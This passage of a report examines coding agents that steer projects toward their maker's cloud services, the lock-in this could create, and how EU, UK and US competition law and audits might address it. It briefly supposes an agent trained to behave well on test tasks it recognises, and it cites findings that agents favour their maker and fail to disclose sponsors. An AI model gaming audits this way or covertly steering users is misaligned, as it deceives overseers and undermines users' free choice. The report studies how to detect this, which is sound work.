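*gT* > (1 − *a*)*C* + *O*

In the earlier example, the rowing club could save £1,440 over four years by leaving, but moving would cost £2,000. If £1,200 of that cost is rewriting, an agent that halves it brings the total down to £1,400, and the club gains £40 by leaving. If only £400 is rewriting, the other £1,600 is more than the club would save, so it would be better off staying even if the agent did all the rewriting for free.

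The time that agents save on a code migration is therefore an estimate of *a*, and we also need *C* and *O* to work out how far lock-in has weakened. A company that uses agents to replace one library with another in its own code may not have to move any data, so its savings would probably overstate what agents save a customer who leaves a cloud.

Developers seem to use AI much less for the work included in *O* than for writing code. In Stack Overflow's results, 67% used it to write code in familiar areas, but only 20% used it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems. Malo and colleagues cite a benchmark on which agents still struggled to configure and connect business systems with many parts. Use of AI for this work may be growing. In Anthropic's records, the share of Claude Code sessions spent on operating software, which includes deployment and configuration, rose from 14% to 21%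 in seven months.

Some evidence suggests that coding agents already affect what companies buy. Malo and colleagues cite a McKinsey survey from May and June 2026, with 1,719 responses, in which 32% said their organisation had skipped at least one software purchase because it could build what it needed with coding agents. The survey doesn't show how much money this involved or whether the replacements work well. Purchased software's share of US investment grew, and Malo and colleagues say their data can't identify the effect of agents. Deciding not to buy software is also easier than leaving a product already in use, because there are no records to move or users to interrupt.

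Agents can also make leaving harder. If they produce more complex code, as the Cursor study found, there is more to rewrite and test. Agents in VIBench also tended to keep using the first provider in later files. A developer who let an agent write the database code may not know which parts depend on the provider. An agent can search for them, but someone still has to judge whether it found them all before the club switches off the old site.

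### From an assistant's choice to a customer who can't leave

None of these studies follows projects from an assistant's choice of provider to a later attempt to leave. An experiment could randomize the order in which an agent sees suitable providers for new projects whose owners have stated no preference, then follow those projects over time. VIBench found a large gap between first place (67%) and last place (30%), so the order should strongly affect which provider a project starts with.

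Researchers have already done parts of this. *Social Proof is in the Pudding* (2026) compared treated and untreated Python packages, all of them real, to test whether signs of popularity increase downloads, and its subtitle describes the result as a "(non)-impact". *From Conversation to Contribution* (2026) links developers' conversations with coding assistants to later activity in their projects. Records of such conversations would show whether a developer asked for the provider, questioned it or never mentioned it.

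To tell locked-in customers from satisfied ones, the researchers could offer a randomly chosen half of the projects a free move to a comparable provider after a year. If 6% of projects leave without the offer and 21% leave with it, the difference, 15% of projects, is the share locked in by the cost of moving. The true share might be higher, because even a free move takes some of the owner's time and carries some risk.

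With 1,000 projects in each group and the rates from VIBench, putting the vendor's service first would bring the vendor 370 extra projects. If 15% of those were locked in, the vendor would gain about 55 locked-in customers. But the same projects would otherwise have started with other providers, and some would have been locked in there. The experiment would have to count lock-in at every provider to show whether steering increases lock-in overall or mainly determines which company benefits. The company that runs the agent would have the records of the original choices, but the cloud providers would have the records of who left and what they had been paying.

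## Investigations and rules on bundling and self-preferencing

Competition authorities can order both kinds of company to hand over these records. Their completed cases concern search results and office software, but they settle some questions that a case about a coding assistant would raise. In the open inquiries, the authorities have so far said only what they suspect or propose.

### Google's comparison-shopping service

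In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for favouring its own comparison-shopping service, which shows what different shops charge for a product. Google displayed this service in a box with pictures at or near the top of its search results. Rival services appeared among the ordinary results, where some of Google's algorithms tended to push them down. Google did not apply those algorithms to its own service. The Commission found that, on average, even the highest-placed rival appeared only on the fourth page of results.

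The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, dismissed Google's last appeal in September 2024. It held that a dominant company does not automatically break the law by treating its own products better than a competitor's. The Commission must also show that the treatment departs from normal competition and could restrict competition. In Google's case, rivals got much of their traffic from its search engine, users mostly clicked the first few results, and the rivals could not effectively replace the visitors they lost.

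The Commission found that moving the top result to third place cut its clicks by about half. Traffic to some rivals fell by 85% in the UK and by as much as 92% in Germany after Google demoted them.

Google argued that the Commission was in effect accusing it of refusing to supply a service, which EU law normally treats as abuse only if rivals cannot do without the service. The Court disagreed, because Google already let rivals into its results and the complaint was about unequal terms. If a coding agent can work with any database but keeps choosing its maker's, that looks more like unequal treatment than a refusal to supply.

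A case against an AI vendor could still fail at the first step, which is showing that the vendor is dominant in some market. EU courts generally treat a lasting share of 50% or more as evidence of dominance. In JetBrains' mid-2026 survey, 39% of developers used Claude Code at work, and many use several assistants. Microsoft is more exposed to such a case, since it could be dominant in office software or operating systems and use that position to promote an assistant.

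### Microsoft Teams

Microsoft included Teams, its program for chat and video meetings, in its packages of office software. Slack, which makes a rival program, complained to the European Commission in 2020. In 2024 the Commission told Microsoft that, in its preliminary view, the company had abused a dominant position by tying Teams to the packages. Microsoft had started selling some packages without Teams in 2023, but the Commission thought this was not enough.

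The case ended in September 2025, when the Commission made a set of promises by Microsoft legally binding without finding that Microsoft had broken the law. The CMA's *Notice under section 11(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*, which opened the UK's investigation into Microsoft, quotes several of the Commission's conclusions but notes that they were preliminary and that Microsoft disputes them.

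Companies could use Slack and Teams side by side, and such multi-homing usually weakens lock-in. The Commission's preliminary view was that Teams still had an advantage, because Microsoft's subscribers got it with their subscription whether or not they wanted it, and rival products could not work as well with Microsoft's other products. In passages the CMA quotes, the Commission said that customers were unlikely to switch unless a rival could match that integration, and that buyers often did not consider competing offers.

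Microsoft promised to sell the packages without Teams at a lower price and to let existing customers switch to them. It also promised to let rivals connect to certain Microsoft products and to let customers take their data out of Teams. After rivals and customers commented on its first offer, Microsoft increased the price difference between some packages with and without Teams by 50%. Most of the promises last seven years, and those on connections and data last ten.

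The discount for buying a package without Teams determines how much more than Teams a rival has to be worth to a customer. Suppose the discount is €2 per user each month and a rival costs €5. The rival has to be worth at least €3 more than Teams. If the discount were €3, the rival would have to be worth at least €2 more.

A company that gets a coding assistant in a package it already pays for could likewise see little reason to buy another. But developers have found it easier to ignore a bundled assistant than office workers have to ignore Teams. GitHub Copilot lost users in JetBrains' surveys despite its place in Microsoft's editor. One reason may be that a developer can change assistants alone, while a chat program is useful only if colleagues use it too.

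### The UK test for strategic market status

The UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 lets the CMA set rules for a large company without first proving that it broke the law. The CMA has to designate the company as having strategic market status (SMS) in a particular "digital activity". The company must have a turnover above £25 billion worldwide or £1 billion in the UK, and the activity must have a link to the UK. The CMA must then find two things:

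- The company has substantial and entrenched market power in the activity, looking at least five years ahead.
- It has a position of strategic significance. This can mean that it is very large, that many other businesses rely on it, that it could extend its power into other activities, or that it strongly influences how other businesses behave.

The position of coding assistants is difficult to predict five years ahead, because their shares of users have doubled or fallen by a third within months, while that of Windows is easier to predict. In October 2025 the CMA designated Google in general search and included the AI-generated answers in its search results. It left out Google's Gemini assistant but kept that under review.

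A designation imposes no rules of conduct by itself, as EconoTimes' *CMA Publishes Microsoft Software Review Responses Ahead of 2027 Decision* (2026) notes. The CMA can then set conduct requirements, which the law firm Macfarlanes, in *Getting down to business*, describes as "bespoke legal obligations". Under the Act, these requirements can stop a company from using the designated activity to favour its own products, pushing users to take its other products, or restricting how rivals' products connect.

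### What the UK's Microsoft case covers

The CMA opened its Microsoft investigation on 14 May 2026 and proposed a designation on 16 October. According to its *Proposed decision* (2026) page, the CMA published the responses on 2 December and must decide by 13 February 2027. It can extend that deadline by up to three months for special reasons.

The proposal covers five activities. The table lists the products that the CMA expected in May to be in scope, with worldwide shares from its completed cloud investigation.

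| Activity | Products | Microsoft's share |
|---|---|---|
| Office software suites | Word, Excel, Outlook, Teams and others | 80–90% in 2022 |
| PC operating systems | Windows 10 and 11 | 90–100% in 2023 |
| Server operating systems | Windows Server | 70–80% of revenue in 2023 |
| Relational databases | SQL Server | 20–40% from 2019 to 2023 |
| Security software | Entra, Intune, Defender | None given |

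The completed cloud investigation found that Microsoft had significant market power in each of the first four, but this finding doesn't settle whether that power is entrenched in the sense the new Act requires.

Microsoft 365 Copilot is a different product from GitHub Copilot. It answers questions about a company's emails and documents and helps write new ones. In May the CMA said the first activity was likely to include the Copilot features in Word, Excel and similar programs, and the assistant in the Microsoft 365 Copilot app. It also planned to investigate whether AI assistants belonged in each of the other four activities.

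The CMA did not name GitHub, Visual Studio or VS Code, although the campaign group CFSL had asked it to include GitHub and VS Code. The CMA's list was not exhaustive, and it defines each activity by what a product does, so the CMA could add other products. But hosting or editing code does not obviously fit any of the five descriptions. The anonymous provider of AI services says the cloud investigation also found significant market power in Visual Studio, but the CMA did not rely on that finding when it opened the case.

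This limits what the CMA could do about GitHub Copilot. It could stop Microsoft from using Windows or its office software to promote Copilot, for instance by offering a Microsoft 365 discount only to customers who also take GitHub. The CMA would find it harder to act on Copilot's place on GitHub's own pages or its early access to VS Code's interfaces. These involve products outside the five activities, so the CMA would probably have to show that the conduct strengthened Microsoft's position in one of those activities.

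### Possible rules for Microsoft

Alongside the proposed designation, the CMA published a roadmap of possible interventions. The CMA's *Microsoft's business software ecosystem* (2026) page describes the roadmap as an indicative list of areas where it would gather more evidence, so the roadmap does not yet commit the CMA to any rule. The areas include the cost of running Microsoft's software on rival clouds, connections with other companies' products, AI features in office software, communication tools and security software.

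The CMA plans to look at whether customers can freely choose AI tools and whether other providers can compete with Copilot on equal terms, as Woollacott (2026) reports in *Microsoft’s business software practices under scrutiny by UK markets regulator*. It also plans to investigate how Microsoft bundles its software, and wants developers to be able to connect their products to that software more easily. The CMA listed default settings among the possible limits on choice when it opened the case.

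For an assistant like Microsoft 365 Copilot, a rule on whether rivals can connect to a customer's emails and files may matter more than a rule on defaults. Microsoft's Satya Nadella has called the data beneath Microsoft 365 the most important database for any company that uses Microsoft. A rival assistant that appeared next to Copilot in Word would be a poor substitute if it could not search that data. Customers would have more reason to seek out a rival that could, even if it had no button in Word.

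The CMA is also collecting evidence on cloud switching outside the Microsoft case. On 19 November it began asking cloud developers how they use Kubernetes, a free system for running software across many machines, and identity and access management, which controls who and what can use each service. Both affect how hard it is to move an application to another cloud. If an agent builds a site to run on Kubernetes, other clouds can run it too, but its access rules may still be written for one provider.

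### Objections and support

Microsoft says the CMA is investigating at least five distinct products and that its platform is open to partners and competitors. In its later response, Microsoft argued that the proposed scope was too broad and that commercial success does not prove entrenched power. It also said customers choose its products for their value and can use alternatives alongside them.

The objection about scope is strongest for SQL Server, because a share of 20–40% would be a weak basis for a designation on its own. Windows, with a share above 90%, has a strong one. The CMA says it may treat all five activities as one because organisations use them together. It argues that replacing one Microsoft product can break the connections between that product and the others, so a modest share may understate how hard SQL Server is to leave. To support that argument, the CMA needs to show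 that these connections keep customers from switching. It has some evidence from its cloud investigation, in which few SQL Server customers were willing to leave, partly because some of their software ran only on SQL Server.

The Teams case weakens Microsoft's point about alternatives because the Commission thought, at least provisionally, that being in the package gave Teams an advantage even when customers also used a rival.

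The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, sent the CMA *Comments to CMA Regarding Its Strategic Market Status Investigation* (2026). It has long opposed setting special rules for large technology companies in advance and prefers authorities to act on evidence of harm in individual cases. That approach avoids banning useful bundles by mistake, but it is slow. More than five years passed between Slack's complaint and Microsoft's binding promises.

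Supporters of designation emphasise this delay. CFSL argues that AI agents will speed up companies' move from their own computers to the cloud, and that many will have moved to Azure before any rule gives them a freer choice. The Open Cloud Coalition, a group of cloud companies that includes Google, wanted the CMA to publish its roadmap with the proposed decision so that rules could follow quickly, which it did. Google also supported the proposal. Google and the coalition would both gain if Microsoft had to change its terms, so their support is weak evidence that the terms do harm.

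### The US inquiry

News outlets reported in November 2024 that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had opened an investigation of Microsoft, covering its cloud business, software licences, security products and AI. In February 2026 Bloomberg reported that the FTC had sent formal demands for information to Microsoft's competitors. The demands reportedly covered licence terms that make Microsoft's software harder to use on other clouds, and the bundling of AI and security products with Windows and Office.

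The companies have to answer such a demand, but it is not an accusation of breaking the law. The FTC had not brought a case against Microsoft when the report appeared. It can close an investigation without publishing what it learned, so a long silence would not show whether the evidence supported a case.

A US court hearing a case about an integrated coding assistant would probably weigh the benefits of the integration against its harms. An appeals court took that approach in 2001 when it ruled on Microsoft's combination of its web browser with Windows. It held that a general ban on tying was a poor fit for software platforms, because adding a function to a platform can make the platform more useful.

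### Whether an agent's choice is a "ranking"

The EU's Digital Markets Act sets rules for "gatekeepers", companies that run very large services of certain kinds. A gatekeeper may not rank its own products more favourably than similar products from other companies. Unlike ordinary EU competition law, the Act does not require the Commission to show that the favouritism could shut out rivals.

Chat assistants often recommend only one database. The Act's definition of ranking covers the relative prominence of products offered through a virtual assistant, "irrespective of whether only one result is presented or communicated". A gatekeeper's assistant that recommended only the gatekeeper's own database would therefore seem to be ranking.

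An agent that installs a package is a harder case. It has chosen one product over others, and the developer can see which one from the command. But the developer asked for a working booking site, not a recommendation, and the agent may never present the database as a result. The Act also describes a virtual assistant as software that gives access to other services or controls connected devices. An agent that opens an account with a database company seems to fit that description, but one that imports a free charting library may not, because the library isn't a service the agent gives access to.

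Most coding assistants would fall below the user thresholds in the EU's Digital Markets Act, which presumes that a service is an important gateway if it has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. GitHub Copilot had about 20 million users worldwide by July 2025, according to CFSL. A general chatbot could meet the thresholds more easily. The Commission can also designate a smaller service after an investigation, but its first list of gatekeeper services, in September 2023, included no virtual assistants.

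In January 2026 the Commission opened proceedings under the Act to specify how Google must give rival AI services access to the Android features that its Gemini assistant uses. The proceedings concern what rival assistants can do on a phone, not which products Gemini recommends.

### How to prove that a model favours its maker

EU courts treat abuse as objective, so a regulator would not necessarily have to prove intent, and a dominant vendor could be liable for a bias that began by accident in its agent's training examples. Internal messages showing intent would still strengthen the case. A vendor would have a defence if its agent picked the vendor's own database because the agent worked better with it, and the vendor could show the difference in results.

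Google's algorithms were easier to examine than a model is, because the Commission could point to particular rules that demoted rivals and did not apply to Google's own service. A model contains no such rules, but a regulator can investigate inside the company, which Catal and colleagues could not do when they compared finished models in VIBench. The UK Act lets the CMA require a company under SMS investigation to run a specified test, and the Digital Markets Act lets the Commission ask for access to data and algorithms.

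A regulator could use these powers to test one model at several stages. In a hypothetical test, it could give each version the same tasks, with several suitable databases to choose from.

| Version | Picks the vendor's database |
|---|---|
| Before the vendor's further training | 30% |
| After further training | 36% |
| Inside the agent program, with the vendor's prompt and skills | 50% |
| Average of control models in the same tasks | 32% |

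An outsider who compared the finished agent with the control models would see a bias of 18 points but could not explain it. Testing each stage shows that the vendor's prompt and skills added 14 points and its further training added six, while the original model was two points below the controls. The regulator could then read the prompt and remove one instruction at a time. It would also have to check whether the agent completed more tasks successfully with the vendor's database, since that could justify an instruction to favour it.

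These figures would show unequal treatment but not its effect on competition. If an agent brings in a share *a* of a rival's new customers and steering diverts a share *d* of those, the rival loses *a* × *d* of its new customers. A small login company that gets half of its new customers through one agent loses 20% of them if steering diverts 40% of that half. A large cloud company that gets 2% of its new customers that way loses 0.8% at the same rate. Only the first loss is at all like those in Google's case, and the regulator would still have to show that the login company could not find those customers elsewhere.

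### Disclosure, choice screens and prices

The agent program could tell developers when a chosen product belongs to the assistant's maker. It should take this information from a fixed list, because Wu and colleagues found in experiments that models often fail to mention a sponsor. Disclosure is easy to add and keeps every product available, but developers must still find the alternatives themselves, and a client who pays for the hosting but did not use the agent never sees it. De Cornière and Taylor's model showed that disclosure does not always help even the people who see it.

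A choice screen shows users the alternatives. In 2009 Microsoft promised the Commission that it would offer Windows users a choice of web browsers, a remedy that depended on someone checking that the screen kept appearing. Microsoft then left the screen out of a Windows update for more than a year, and over 15 million people did not see it. The Commission fined Microsoft €561 million in 2013.

An agent could show a similar screen before it adds the first hosted database to a project. It would have to list the providers in random order, since agents in VIBench were much more likely to choose the one listed first, and people may be too. If it asked about every library, developers would soon click without reading, so it makes more sense to ask only about choices that are hard to reverse, such as the rowing club's database and login service, and to skip the question if the project's instructions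 already name one.

Requiring a company to sell a product separately works only if the version without it costs less. In 2004 the Commission made Microsoft offer a version of Windows without its media player. Microsoft charged the same for both versions, and hardly anyone bought the one without the player. Microsoft's Teams promises avoid this problem by requiring a lower price for the version without Teams. For an AI vendor, the equivalent might be to let customers use its subscriptions in other companies' agent programs. This remedy would not affect which database an agent picks if there is no bundle or price difference.

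### Equal access and audits

A rule on interfaces would let rival assistants use the same features of an editor or office program as the vendor's own. The Commission ordered something similar in 2004, when it told Microsoft to give makers of rival server software the information they needed to make their products work with Windows. It fined Microsoft €280.5 million in 2006 for supplying incomplete information and €899 million in 2008 for charging too much for it, though a court later reduced the second fine to €860 million. A rule for a code editor would therefore need to specify when rivals get each new interface, what the documentation must contain and whether rivals have to pay.

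The rule would help rival assistants but might not help rival databases, because a developer could be choosing among equally well-connected assistants that each favour their own maker's cloud.

Equal treatment inside the assistant is harder to design. After the Commission's shopping decision, Google let other comparison services bid for places in its shopping box. If an AI vendor did the same, database companies would pay to be the agent's choice. The agent would then favour the highest bidder instead of its maker's own product, and the rowing club might be no better off. A rule could instead require the vendor to apply the same instructions and tests to every provider, which would still let the agent prefer a better product.

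Only an audit could check whether the vendor followed such a rule. Suppose an unbiased version of an agent picks the vendor's database in 30% of tasks. An auditor would need about 1,400 separate tasks for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of five percentage points at the usual significance level. Detecting a two-point rise would take about 8,400. Running both versions on the same tasks would reduce these numbers, but repeating a few tasks many times would not be a good substitute for testing many different ones, because a model may be biased towards its maker's products in one kind of project and not in another.

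The vendor could also train its agent to behave well on test tasks it recognised, so the auditor would have to keep some tasks secret. A model update can reverse an agent's preferences, as Amplifying found, so the auditor would have to repeat the test for each major release and whenever the vendor changed the agent's instructions.
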